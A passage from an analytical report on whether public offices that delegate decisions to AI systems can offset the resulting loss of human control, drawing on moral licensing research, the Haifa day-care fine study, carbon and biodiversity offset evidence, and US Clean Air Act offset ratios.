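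Safety funding has grown too. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though these totals count some grants twice. The 2026 figure falls within the range that Dickens thought would cancel all the industry's harm, so either the industry now does little net harm or the range was too low. If safety work needs 10 to 100 times what these funders gave in 2025, it would cost $5.7 billion to $57 billion a year.

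It is also unclear what counts as safety funding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical work on AI resilience, whereas Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety this year.

OpenAI's latest funding round provides newer inputs for the middle of the model. Dina reports that the company is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The valuation is again about 36 times revenue, but the new money is 1.6% of it, well below Dickens's 5%. (Anthropic raised over $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, or about 7%.) OpenAI would therefore raise 57 cents for each dollar of revenue. If the industry spends $100 billion a year, the donation would be between 3 and 33 cents per dollar. Dividing by the $745 billion instead gives between half a cent and 4 cents.

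These are averages, and Dickens found no useful evidence on how much funding *one more* dollar of revenue brings in. His model also counts only the new money from investors, although the company can spend the subscription fee too. Adding the fee would raise the lower estimate in the table from 3 cents to 8 cents.

### What more safety money buys

In the model, the benefit of safety spending is proportional to the amount spent, so a billionth of the necessary money would cancel a billionth of the harm. Dickens admits that money alone can't make AI safe. The commenter who thought safety research was short of ideas and talent made a similar point, although Ben Garfinkel of GovAI replied to Ladish that a lack of money was holding his organisation back. A donation may achieve very little if the group receiving it can't find anyone suitable to hire, while the same sum might let another group hire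 someone it has already found.

Computing power raises the same difficulty. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares ways to provide more of it for safety research. If much of the progress in safety happens without dedicated computing power, adding more helps relatively little, and slowing the development of more powerful AI helps more because it gives that progress time. A donor who speeds up AI and pays for safety research as an offset might then be choosing the less useful of the two remedies.

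Both the harm and the offset may also depend on AI companies' valuations. The Next Web reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, forecasts that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. A subscription that raises a company's valuation might therefore also raise the amount its shareholders give to safety. That would reduce the donation a subscriber owes, but safety research would also lose funding whenever AI shares fell, even if the systems already in use were as dangerous as before.

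### What a subscription price misses

The main problem with applying Dickens's model to the housing office is that it covers the harm of bringing a dangerous superintelligent AI closer, not the harm of people being unable to contest decisions.

The office has to base the size of its offset on what it delegates, not on what it pays for the software. Suppose it pays $100,000 a year for an AI system. At 87 cents per dollar, it would owe $87,000 to AI safety charities, whether the system decides all 10,000 appeals or only sorts the files for officers. If the office ran a free model on its own computers, it would pay no AI company and owe nothing, yet claimants would lose the same hearings. If competition halved the price of AI, the offset would halve while the loss of control stayed the same.

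Calculating the size of an offset requires an estimate of how much control the delegation removes, a unit that measures both the loss and the restoration, and a correction for quality.

#### Estimating the loss

The office can count part of the local loss, since 10,000 claimants a year will no longer have a hearing. Even this count involves a judgment about which hearings matter most. If 1,000 of the appeals concern evictions, and the office counts each of these as five ordinary hearings, the loss rises from 10,000 to 14,000.

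The pooled loss is much harder to estimate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control could decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority. The paper suggests borrowing methods from forecasting or following institutions over many years, but first someone has to define gradual disempowerment precisely enough to look for it.

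Researchers have made more progress with individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses real conversations with AI assistants, including some in which the assistant writes a complete script for a personal decision and the user seems to follow it word for word. It concentrates on individual users because their disempowerment is easier to study. But people can also lose control without using a chatbot or being misled by one, as when a claimant loses a hearing or a city loses its last trained officer.

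The office could guess at a range for the pooled loss, as Dickens did for the harm from AI companies. The gap between the median and the mean would probably be even wider than in Dickens's estimate, because the range would have to include a tiny chance of helping to cause a permanent loss of control.

#### Finding a shared unit

The office can measure an offset in hearings if it takes away some hearings and pays for others. To compare 10,000 hearings with an inspector who can switch the AI system off, or with a citizens' assembly, it needs a more general measure of control.

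Sienicki and Sienicki use an index of human agency that runs from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong and effective influence. They acknowledge that the index doesn't show who holds the influence or which decisions people can still contest. This is a serious gap for offsetting. If half the residents of a city are at 0.9 and the other half at 0.5, the average is 0.7. Raising the first group to 1 and lowering the second to 0.4 leaves that average unchanged. An office that looked only at the average could take influence from people who appeal benefit decisions, give it to people who already had plenty, and report that it had fully offset the loss.

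*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes measures of power that account for how it is distributed among people and over time. It treats people as having power if they can achieve a wide variety of goals. A claimant who can get a wrong decision overturned, and so keep a home, has more power in this sense. But the paper does not examine people's ability to influence *other* people's power. Officers have this ability when they can refuse to apply an unjust rule, and much of their value to the public comes from it.

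#### Correcting for quality

The correction for quality can change the office's decision even if the office counts only hearings and treats them all as equal. At a q of 0.19, it needs 52,000 claimed hearings. At £100 each, these would cost £5.2 million, more than twice the £2 million a year that the delegation saves.

The plan breaks even when q is 0.5, meaning that £2 million buys 20,000 claimed hearings and half of them are real. If q is lower, an office that insisted on matching the loss would save money by keeping its officers.

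### Why a fixed price would fail

Later delegations may well remove more control than earlier ones, so the amount charged to each office may have to differ. Economists call such an amount a *shadow price*, meaning a money value given to a harm that has no market price, so that a decision can take it into account. A single shadow price, calculated once for all offices, would work only if every delegation removed the same amount of control.

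*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a simple model of how this could happen. It concerns mistakes by an AI system, some of whose actions a person reviews. The more actions nobody reviews, the more harm each one is likely to do, because mistakes spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected harm from each unreviewed action is

h × (1 + βa)

where h is the harm when almost everything gets a review, a is the share of actions that don't get one, and β measures how easily mistakes spread. In the paper's example, h is a third of the cost of a review, and the cheapest policy is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. Its formula implies that removing the review from the last action adds about three and a half times as much expected harm as removing it from the first.

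Human control could follow the same pattern. When the first office in a city automates, officers in other departments can still notice its faults or help to take the work back. When the fifth automates, few such people may be left. Suppose five offices automate in turn, and restoring one unit of control costs £1,000:

| Office | Control lost | Cost of restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 units | £100,000 |
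| Second | 150 units | £150,000 |
| Third | 200 units | £200,000 |
| Fourth | 250 units | £250,000 |
| Fifth | 300 units | £300,000 |

If the city charges each office £100,000, the right amount for the first, it collects £500,000 and can restore only half of the 1,000 units. If it charges the average, £200,000, it collects enough to restore everything, provided all five go ahead. But that charge deters a first office that would save £150,000, although repairing its damage costs only £100,000, and lets a fifth office that would save £250,000 go ahead, although repairing its damage costs £300,000.

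A perfect offset might prevent this. If each office restored all 100 units before the next one automated, every delegation might cause the same loss as the first. The loss from each delegation would still rise if other cities automated without offsetting, or if the offsets restored less than claimed.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about taxes. It calculates the tax that would make people who replace human effort with AI take account of the cost to everybody else, including the added risk to the whole system and the pressure on competitors to do the same. The right tax depends on the state of the system and is higher after a long period without problems. A city would probably be tempted to do the opposite and lower its price after several quiet years.

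### Money spent and control restored

Raising the price with each delegation would still not guarantee that the money restored any human control. The city could spend £1 million on officers one year and £1.2 million the next because wages had risen, without providing any more hearings. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a firm can pay a tax on a harm without changing the practice that causes it, and that some harms are irreversible even with compensation.

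Money can also pay for oversight that does little to keep people in control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against including a person in the process merely to take the blame, without real control over the outcome. A city that hired ten such people could show auditors their salaries, job titles and signatures on 10,000 decisions.

To measure how much control it has restored, the housing office should record what people were able to change. It could publish how many claimants reached an officer, how often the officer departed from the AI system's advice, and how often the office then carried out the officer's decision. A high number of reversals wouldn't prove that the officers were right, and a low number might only mean that the system made few mistakes, so the office would still need the test with randomly attached advice. But the office could use these figures to detect a loss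 of control that the budget wouldn't show, since any of them could fall to zero while the budget stayed the same.

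## Whether offsets and prices lead people to do more harm

Even an offset of the right size could backfire if it led cities to delegate more than they otherwise would. People who call carbon offsets indulgences often have this fear in mind. It could come true at the housing office in three ways:

- *Moral licensing*: having funded reviewers in another city, officials feel they have earned some leeway and approve the next delegation more easily.
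- *A fine that people read as a price*: once automating an appeal carries a set charge, officials stop seeing it as something to avoid and start seeing it as something they can buy.
- *Cheap substitution*: funding a hearing elsewhere costs less than keeping an officer, so an office that has promised to protect human decisions keeps its promise the cheaper way.

It matters which of these mechanisms is at work. Moral licensing could affect decisions that have nothing to do with the offset, such as whether to automate parking fines. People could come to see a charge as a price even if the money did no good. Substitution doesn't depend on anyone's conscience, and it would stop if hearings elsewhere became expensive enough.

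### Good deeds with and without an audience

*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues) traces the idea to a 2001 experiment on hiring. People who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a White applicant for another, as if the earlier choice had proved that they weren't prejudiced. Later experimenters reported that people cheated more, gave less to charity or chose more luxuries after doing, remembering or even imagining a good deed.

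*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants. On average, people who had done a good deed behaved worse than the others by a modest 0.31 standard deviations (d = 0.31). In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the person who had done the good deed would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if good deeds had no effect.

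The average is probably too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that don't. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried two corrections. One uses the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, and it reduced d to −0.05, which is effectively zero. The other estimates how often studies that find no effect go unpublished, and it reduced d to 0.18. They think −0.05 may be too low and 0.18 too high.

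Attempts to repeat the experiments have mostly failed. In a well-known 2009 experiment, people who wrote about themselves using words such as "caring" then gave less to charity than people who wrote with neutral words, but each group had only 14 to 17 members. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* repeated the procedure in three studies, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and found no such effect in any of the three. About half the participants had ignored the instructions, for instance by writing about somebody else, but excluding them didn't produce the effect either.

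Donnelly and colleagues retested 25 findings from across the field, with samples two and a half times the original size. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original results and 8% of the new ones. Another 20% of the new results showed the opposite: people who had done one good thing went on to do more. Those cases included experiments on environmental behaviour and charitable giving, which are closer to offsetting than most of the others.

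Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, offer an explanation for the failed replications. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which other people could see what participants did with those in which nobody could. After correction for publication bias, the effect was g = 0.51 when participants were observed and −0.01 when they were not (g is almost the same measure as d). Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, where participants are usually alone.

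If Rotella and colleagues are right, a good deed mainly changes how harshly people expect others to judge them and has little effect on how they judge themselves. However, they compared separate experiments, and those with an audience may differ from the rest in other ways.

A city's offset has a large audience because the council votes on it and the press office announces it. The figure of 0.51 is therefore more relevant to the housing office than the figure for people acting alone. But the experiments measured individuals, usually within minutes of the good deed, while a committee might consider the next delegation a year later with different members.

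The figures from Rotella and colleagues also aren't a reason for the city to offset in secret. They compare people who had done a good deed with people who hadn't, when both groups had an audience. They don't show that people behave worse when others are watching, and an audience may discourage bad behaviour in both groups.

### Parents who paid to be late

The best-known evidence that a fine can increase the behaviour it punishes comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how many parents collected their children late each week for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child whenever a parent was at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

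| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose for several weeks after the fine began, settled at about twice its original level and stayed there after the fine ended. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and it was less than the price of an hour of babysitting. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect that a very large one would have stopped parents from coming late.

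"A Fine Is a Price" explains the result by what parents could learn from the fine. The contract gave a closing time but no penalty for missing it. A parent who was often late might have worried that the manager would eventually do something serious, such as refuse to keep the child. Once the fine was introduced, parents could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. They still knew this after the fine was removed, so they had no reason to become punctual again.

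Another explanation is that the fine led parents to see lateness as buying extra childcare rather than imposing on a teacher who had to stay behind. This view could also outlast the fine, because a sense of obligation may be easier to destroy than to rebuild.

Econlib quotes the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who "found it difficult to believe" that the experiment could have taken place as described. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, report a follow-up with changes he had suggested, including that the managers agree to take his calls about it. They again used ten centres and a fine of 10 shekels, and this time recorded each family's lateness. Lateness rose in the centres with the fine and rose a little further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before.

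Other evidence suggests that fines reduce lateness, as most people would expect. In an online survey about a hypothetical day-care centre, respondents said that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended. Such answers are weaker evidence than real pick-up times, but lateness also fell in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups there fell by 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

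The town had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the fall. But its fine was very different from the one in Haifa. Parents had helped to design it, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine increased with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases. If Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is right, the possibility of exclusion should matter, because parents in Asnières knew that something worse than a fine could follow.

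A manager at the housing office who wants to automate appeals may be in the same position as the Haifa parents before the fine. She doesn't know whether the council, the courts or the local newspaper will object, and this may make her cautious. If the city then announces a £100 charge for each automated appeal, she learns that the worst consequence is probably a bill. Dropping the charge a year later might not make her cautious again.

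She learns less from an offset the office chooses for itself, because nobody with power over the office has agreed to be satisfied with it. The danger that the offset will be treated as a price grows if the council accepts it as settling the matter, or if other cities start to quote the same figure.

### Households that offset their electricity

Harding and Rapson (2018), in *Does Absolution Promote Sin?*, studied people who bought an offset, unlike the people in lab experiments or those facing day-care fines. In 2007 the Californian utility PG&E began offering to offset all the emissions from a customer's electricity for a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, on top of a price of 12 to 34 cents. The offset cost the average participant $1.35 a month. Harding and Rapson compared 748 households that joined with 13,449 that never did.

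They conclude that joining raised a household's electricity use by 1 to 3%. In their simplest comparison, use rose by 1.8% in the month after joining. The paper's text calls this significant at the 95% level, but its table shows significance only at the 90% level. The long-run estimate, 0.6%, was too small to distinguish from no change.

The months before joining make the result harder to interpret. Households cut their use by about 4% over the six months before they joined, then increased it by about 3% when they joined. Harding and Rapson think people stopped trying to save electricity once they could offset it. But people who try to save electricity often give up after a few months anyway, and these households ended up using slightly less than they had six months earlier. Harding and Rapson also acknowledge that some may have joined because they expected to use more, for instance if they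 felt guilty about a new air conditioner.

Their explanation doesn't require moral licensing. They assume that a household which cares about the climate takes two costs into account when it uses another kilowatt-hour, namely the price and a pang of conscience. After joining, it pays the price and the offset charge but feels no pang. In symbols, it uses electricity until the value of one more unit equals

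- before joining: p + δc
- after joining: p + π

where p is the price, π is the offset charge, c is the harm the household thinks it would add and δ is how much it cares. Use goes up if π is less than δc. Since π was only a quarter of a cent, even a mild conscience would be enough. A household that behaves like this isn't making excuses for itself. If the offset works, it really does have less reason to hold back.

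Harding and Rapson also cite research on a programme that sold green electricity in Memphis, Tennessee. Households that bought the minimum amount used 2.5% more electricity after enrolling, while those that bought more didn't change their use. The minimum buyers may have wanted to feel that they had done their part while spending as little as possible. Their purchases still reduced pollution overall, because the extra electricity caused less pollution than the green electricity avoided.

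### Companies that kept their offsets and companies that left

For companies, the temptation is less about conscience than about cost. Lauer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation?*, set out four ways in which offsets could affect a company's efforts to cut its own emissions:

- The company has a fixed climate target and uses offsets to meet it more cheaply, so it cuts less.
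- The company has a fixed climate budget and spends part of it on offsets, so it has less money for cuts.
- The company sets a target only because offsets are available. It then has to pay for each tonne it doesn't cut, so it may cut more.
- The company would have set a target anyway but sets a tougher one because offsets are available. It might then cut more, less or the same amount.

Several industry studies found that companies using offsets cut their emissions faster. In one by the ratings firm Sylvera, buyers cut theirs by 6.2% a year and non-buyers by 3.4%. But the difference was smaller without airlines, whose emissions had collapsed during the pandemic, and companies that buy offsets may be more motivated to cut emissions. In a review funded by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, Lauer and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that no study had shown whether offsets cause companies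 to cut their emissions more or less.

In *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, Stolz and Probst (2025) examined 89 large oil and gas companies, airlines and carmakers, which together used about a quarter of all voluntary offsets in 2022. They found that the number of offsets a company used was not significantly related to the change in its direct emissions over about five years or to the ambition of its targets.

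One likely reason is that most companies spend very little on offsets. Even the five largest buyers spent on average only 1% as much on offsets as on new equipment and other long-term investments, and Shell spent at most 0.25%. Companies also change their minds easily. Many airlines just offer offsets for passengers to buy at checkout.

Two airlines were the exceptions. In 2020, Delta promised to spend $1 billion over ten years on becoming climate neutral, a budget that covered both offsets and cuts to its own emissions. After three years it had spent $284 million on offsets. If it was spending $100 million a year, this left only $16 million for everything else over that time. EasyJet gave up large-scale offsetting in 2022 and said it would put the money into reducing its own emissions. Both cases fit Lauer and colleagues' description of a fixed budget, although Delta later said it would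 need more money.

Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro (2026), in *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market*, used a scandal to test whether buying offsets affects companies' own emissions. In January 2023, The Guardian and two partners reported that most rainforest offsets from the largest certifier were worthless. Prices fell, and some companies stopped buying offsets while others kept buying them. Panizza and colleagues compared how the two groups' direct emissions per unit of revenue, which they call intensity, changed.

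Companies that left the offset market reduced this intensity by about 12.7% more than companies that stayed. The gap was still 7.4% when Panizza and colleagues treated every offset as fully effective and subtracted it from the buyer's emissions, though this result was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. They found no clear difference in emissions from purchased energy or in total emissions intensity, which includes emissions from suppliers and customers.

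Companies that cut their purchases by at least 70% but didn't stop showed no clear improvement either. Panizza and colleagues suggest that a company's incentives change only if it leaves completely. But the estimate for companies that only cut back is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for leaving.

#### What the companies' model explains

Panizza and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with moral licensing, but their model includes no psychology. In the model, a company has promised to keep its net emissions below some level, and it cuts its own emissions only until the next tonne would cost more than an offset. Suppose it must reduce its net emissions by 100 tonnes, and cutting the first tonne costs £1, the second £2 and so on. If offsets cost £20 per tonne, the company cuts 20 tonnes itself and buys offsets for the other 80. If it can't buy offsets, it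 has to cut all 100 itself. The company substitutes offsets for its own cuts because they are cheaper, and it would do this even if every offset were perfect.

The model can explain why companies that stay in the market have higher emissions before subtracting offsets. It can't explain the 7.4% gap that remains after subtracting them, because in the model a company reaches the same net emissions with or without offsets. That gap could be due to chance or to differences between the companies that left and the ones that stayed.

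Such differences are likely because companies chose whether to leave. EasyJet announced its decision in late 2022, before the January investigation, along with plans for newer aircraft and cleaner fuel. A company that already plans to cut its emissions needs offsets less, so the plan could explain both the departure and the cuts. Panizza and colleagues control for permanent differences between companies and for changes that affected all of them in a given year, but neither control removes the effect of a plan that only some companies made in 2022.

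#### Why both studies could be right

Stolz and Probst found no difference between companies that used offsets and companies that didn't, while Panizza and colleagues found a large difference between companies that gave up offsets and companies that kept them. These results are compatible. Suppose companies that buy offsets care more about the climate and would cut emissions by 5% a year without them, while other companies cut 3%. If offsets make the buyers relax and also cut only 3%, a comparison of buyers with non-buyers will find no difference. But a buyer that gives up offsets will go back to cutting 5%, which is more than the buyers that keep them.

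The studies also differ in their data and measures. Stolz and Probst had emissions data for only 78 companies in their main comparison, too few to detect a small effect, and most of their data end in 2022. They looked at total direct emissions rather than emissions per unit of revenue, which a company can lower just by raising its prices.

Stolz and Probst's spending figures make it hard to read the 12.7% as the effect of leaving. If a company spends 1% as much on offsets as on its investments, moving that money into its own operations can't achieve much. Leaving would have to work another way, probably by forcing the company to find new money to keep a promise it had been keeping with cheap offsets. This is possible for companies such as Shell and Eni, whose climate targets allow offsets, but less plausible for a company that offsets only its staff's business trips.

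### How much extra harm cancels an offset

Some increase in harmful acts doesn't make an offset useless. Suppose people perform N acts, each of which does an amount of harm h, so the total is N × h. They then start to offset every act, but only a share q of each offset is real (the quality fraction). The net harm from each act falls to h × (1 − q). If the number of acts also rises by a share r because offsets are available, the total becomes

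N × (1 + r) × h × (1 − q)

This is more than the original N × h only if (1 + r) × (1 − q) is greater than 1, which is the same as

r > q ÷ (1 − q)

| Share of the offset that is real (q) | Increase in acts at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 900% |

The households in California were far below this limit. Even if only a tenth of each offset had been real, their electricity use would have had to rise by 11% to reach it, nearly four times Harding and Rapson's highest estimate. With a rise of 3%, the programme would have increased emissions only if less than 3% of each offset was real. The rise would still have reduced the benefit. At a q of 0.2, for example, emissions would have fallen by 17.6% instead of 20%.

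The rule needs a small change for companies, which rarely offset everything. If a company buys offsets for a share c of its emissions, c × q takes the place of q. Suppose that leaving the market really would make a company cut its emissions by 12%, which is roughly what Panizza and colleagues' estimate implies. If it stays, its offsets must be worth at least 12% of its emissions to make up for the missed cut:

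| Share of emissions the company offsets (c) | Lowest q that makes up for the missed cut |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.60 |
| 10% | no offset is good enough |

Shell offset about 10% of the emissions from its operations and purchased energy. Such a company could do more harm by staying in the market even if all its offsets were perfect. But because it offsets so little, it may not have relaxed its own efforts by anywhere near 12%.

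The rule also assumes that every act does the same amount of harm and that q stays the same when people buy more offsets, though q could change if they use up the good projects first. Finally, it assumes that the offsets caused the increase in acts, rather than something else, such as a hot summer.

### Offices that buy AI systems

Suppose 100 housing offices of the same size would automate their appeals even without offsets. With offsets, each office that automates also funds as many hearings elsewhere as it takes away, at the q of 0.19 from the earlier example. Under the rule, offsetting does more harm than good if it persuades at least 24 other offices to automate too. Each of those 24 would otherwise have kept its officers, so it replaces 10,000 human decisions with about 1,900.

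This calculation applies only to the pooled loss. For the local loss, q is zero, so every additional delegation makes things worse.

The limit is also lower if later delegations remove more control than earlier ones. Suppose the city's five offices would lose 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 units of control if they automated in turn. Without offsets, the city would stop after four, losing 700 units. With offsets, it automates all five and loses 1,000 units before any are restored. This 25% rise in the number of automated offices would break even at a q of 0.2 if each office lost the same amount of control. Here, offsets of that quality restore only 200 units, so the net loss is 800 units instead of 700. The city would need a q of at least 0.3 to break even.

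A rise of 1 to 3% is probably a poor guide to how offices would respond. Households pay more when they use more electricity, and they can only use so much, whereas an office saves money each time it automates and may hand over thousands of decisions at once. Companies are a closer comparison because they too can pay somebody else a small sum instead of making an expensive change to their own conduct.

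#### Which appeals the office would automate

Panizza and colleagues' model suggests a further problem, which concerns the choice of appeals. Suppose half of the housing office's 10,000 appeals are simple and take £80 of an officer's time each, while the other half are difficult and take £320. Together they cost £2 million a year. The office promises that the total number of human hearings won't fall, and it can fund a hearing elsewhere for £100. (To keep the sums simple, the AI system costs nothing to run.)

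Automating a simple appeal saves £80 but requires a £100 hearing elsewhere, so the office leaves it with an officer. Automating a difficult appeal saves £320 and requires the same £100 hearing, so the office gives it to the AI system, even though difficult appeals may be the ones where claimants most need a human being. Dividing the work this way saves £1.1 million, compared with £1 million if the office automated everything. The flat price per hearing makes this the cheapest way to keep the promise, so it can happen even if nobody in the office feels licensed to do it.

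If the city made the office pay for a *real* hearing, which costs about £526 when q is 0.19, leaving even a difficult appeal with an officer would be cheaper.

Whether the £100 offset increases delegation depends on what the city would have done without it:

| Without offsets, the city would have | Human decisions lost without offsets | Net loss with £100 offsets (q = 0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated every appeal | 10,000 | 4,050 |
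| Kept every officer | 0 | 4,050 |

In both cases, the office automates the 5,000 difficult appeals and restores 950 human decisions elsewhere. If the city was ready to automate everything, the offset helps, because the promise obliges the office to compensate for each appeal it automates. Lauer and colleagues describe this possibility, in which a company accepts a target only because it can use offsets to meet it. If the city would have kept its officers, the same offset does harm by making it acceptable to replace them. To tell these cases apart, a council would need to know what the office was planning before anyone mentioned an offset.

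#### Testing officials and AI systems

None of the individual experiments described above involved officials delegating work to AI. A direct test of licensing could give officials in many cities the same proposal to automate parking appeals. Before the vote, researchers would remind half of the officials that their city has recently planted a thousand trees. Planting trees doesn't restore any human control, so it doesn't make the proposal more reasonable. A reminder about human reviewers would be less useful, because officials might reasonably approve the proposal on the ground that the reviewers made up for some of the lost control.

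Some officials would vote under their own names and others anonymously. If Rotella and colleagues are right, the reminder should increase approval mainly among those who vote publicly. If Donnelly and colleagues' results are a better guide, the reminder should have little effect or even make officials more careful.

Researchers could test an AI system in much the same way. They would have it complete either a task that strengthens human oversight or a neutral task, then count how often it asks permission before making a decision that officials normally make.

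## Rules that limit when an offset may be used

A council may have to decide before anyone has run such experiments whether its offices can offset their delegations. Environmental regulators faced similar uncertainty about developers and polluters. Many responded with rules on when somebody may use an offset, how large it must be, whom it must benefit or what a company may say about it. They wanted to stop people from paying for repairs instead of avoiding the damage.

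### Offsetting as the last step

Biodiversity rules usually put offsets last in a fixed order of steps called the mitigation hierarchy. *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future*, by Maron, von Hase and colleagues, describes this order. A company that wants to build a road through a forest, for example, must first look for a route that avoids the forest. If it can't find one, it must keep the damage as small as possible, and then restore any ground it disturbed only during construction. Only then may it offset the remaining loss by creating or protecting forest elsewhere.

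The offset must also benefit the same species or ecosystems that were harmed, by at least as much as the loss and for at least as long, which is often forever. Research and monitoring don't count on their own, because they don't add any forest. By that standard, a donation that an AI safety group spends on research would not offset a chatbot subscription.

The order is hard to enforce because a regulator can't easily tell how hard a developer looked for alternatives. Maron and colleagues report that offsetting soon became more common than avoidance in parts of Australia and North America. Developers who could offer an offset also had more room to negotiate over projects that planners might once have refused outright.

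Other evidence is more encouraging. When developers used software that showed how much they would have to offset under different layouts, their final plans did much less damage than their first ones. Two studies, in New South Wales and Florida, looked for a rise in deforestation or development approvals after offset policies began, and found none. The price of the offset may matter. Developers who face the full cost of replacing a forest have a reason to avoid it, but they can use a cheap offset to justify clearing it.

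### Losses that no offset can cover

Some species, ecosystems and places are irreplaceable, so Maron and colleagues think developers should not damage them at all. They take a similar view when nobody knows how to replace what a project would destroy. If a quarry would remove the last breeding site of a rare bird, and no one has ever managed to create a new site, the developer can't credibly promise an equal gain, which is a reason to refuse the quarry.

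Someone must still decide which losses belong in this category, and developers have a strong interest in the answer. Maron and colleagues believe that most faults in offset policy have had known solutions for over a decade. They blame slow progress mainly on conflicting interests, since developers often help design the rules and tend to organise against any that would make them pay the full cost. The Australian state of Victoria, for example, lowered its aim from a net gain in biodiversity to no net loss.

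### What "no net loss" has delivered

In the best-known review of the results, *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies*, zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues (2019) searched 15,715 articles and found only 32 reports of observed outcomes for wildlife or habitats. About a third of the policies and individual offsets were reported to achieve no net loss, mostly in wetlands. That share may be too high, because most of the studies measured area, so a hectare of poor new wetland counted the same as a hectare of rich old wetland.

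Under many policies, "no net loss" also allows the total to shrink, as long as it shrinks no more than it would have without the project. Suppose a region has 1,000 hectares of forest, and farmers will clear 200 of them over the next ten years. A mine clears another 100 hectares, and its owner makes up for this by protecting 100 hectares that the farmers would have cleared. The region ends up with 800 hectares, as it would have without the mine. If the farmers were never going to clear the protected land, they still clear 200 hectares elsewhere, and the region ends up with 700.

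A developer therefore gains by exaggerating the threat to the land it protects. According to a World Economic Forum article (2019), the review found no evidence that offsets of this protective kind achieved no net loss, probably because many covered land that was in little danger. Separate studies of such offsets found no additional benefit in New South Wales and little in Victoria. One exception is a large mine in Madagascar, whose offsets were on track to prevent any net loss of forest, but only because people were clearing the surrounding region so quickly. Nobody could evaluate what happened to the many animals and plants the mine had promised to protect.

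Offsets that create habitat have done somewhat better. Most of the wetland that American developers paid for probably wouldn't have existed otherwise, although it still fell short of the area lost by an average of 1,600 acres a year. England has tried to learn from Australia's mistakes by measuring gains against a fixed starting point. Developers there must create or improve habitat and can't earn credit for preventing a loss, which rules out the forestalling offsets that Barry and Cullity also reject.

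Conservation without offsets often disappoints too. Maron and colleagues cite an analysis in which conservation projects improved matters in about two-thirds of cases, and a study finding that protected areas in Costa Rica had prevented deforestation on only about 10% of their land over 37 years. They argue that offsets look unusually bad partly because their target is unusually clear. But a failed offset does more damage than a failed nature reserve. The reserve wastes money, whereas a regulator may have relied on the offset to allow a loss it would otherwise have forbidden.

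### More than one for one, in the same area

The US Clean Air Act sets stricter conditions for large new sources of pollution, such as refineries, in areas that already fail air quality standards. The owner must offset the new plant's pollution by obtaining enough reductions from other sources before it opens. Reductions that the Act already requires don't count. Even with this offset, the plant must meet the lowest achievable emission rate, and the owner's other large plants in the state must comply with the law or be on a schedule to do so. An analysis of other sites, sizes and production methods must also show that the plant's benefits significantly outweigh its environmental and social costs.

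The reductions must generally come from the same polluted area as the new plant. This avoids the problem of the two rivers, where cleaning one river does nothing for people who live beside the other. A state may accept reductions from a different area only if that area is at least as polluted and its emissions contribute to the violation in the plant's area, so that cleaner air there also helps people near the plant. But a polluted area can cover a whole metropolitan region, and a reduction on one side may do little for a neighbourhood on the other.

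The owner must also remove more pollution than the plant adds. For the organic gases that help form ozone, the ratios in the U.S. Code's *Plan submissions and requirements* rise with the severity of the pollution. EPA, the US environmental regulator, lists the same ratios in *Required SIP Elements by Nonattainment Classification*. This report adds the last column of the table, which shows the quality fraction each ratio would need to cover the new pollution.

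| Ozone classification | Tons removed for every 100 added | Lowest q that covers the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 110 | 0.91 |
| Moderate | 115 | 0.87 |
| Serious | 120 | 0.83 |
| Severe | 130 | 0.77 |
| Extreme | 150 | 0.67 |

In Severe and Extreme areas, the figure falls to 120 if the state requires all existing major sources to use the best available control technology. Another provision of the U.S. Code raises it to 200 as a sanction on states that fail to produce or carry out an adequate plan.

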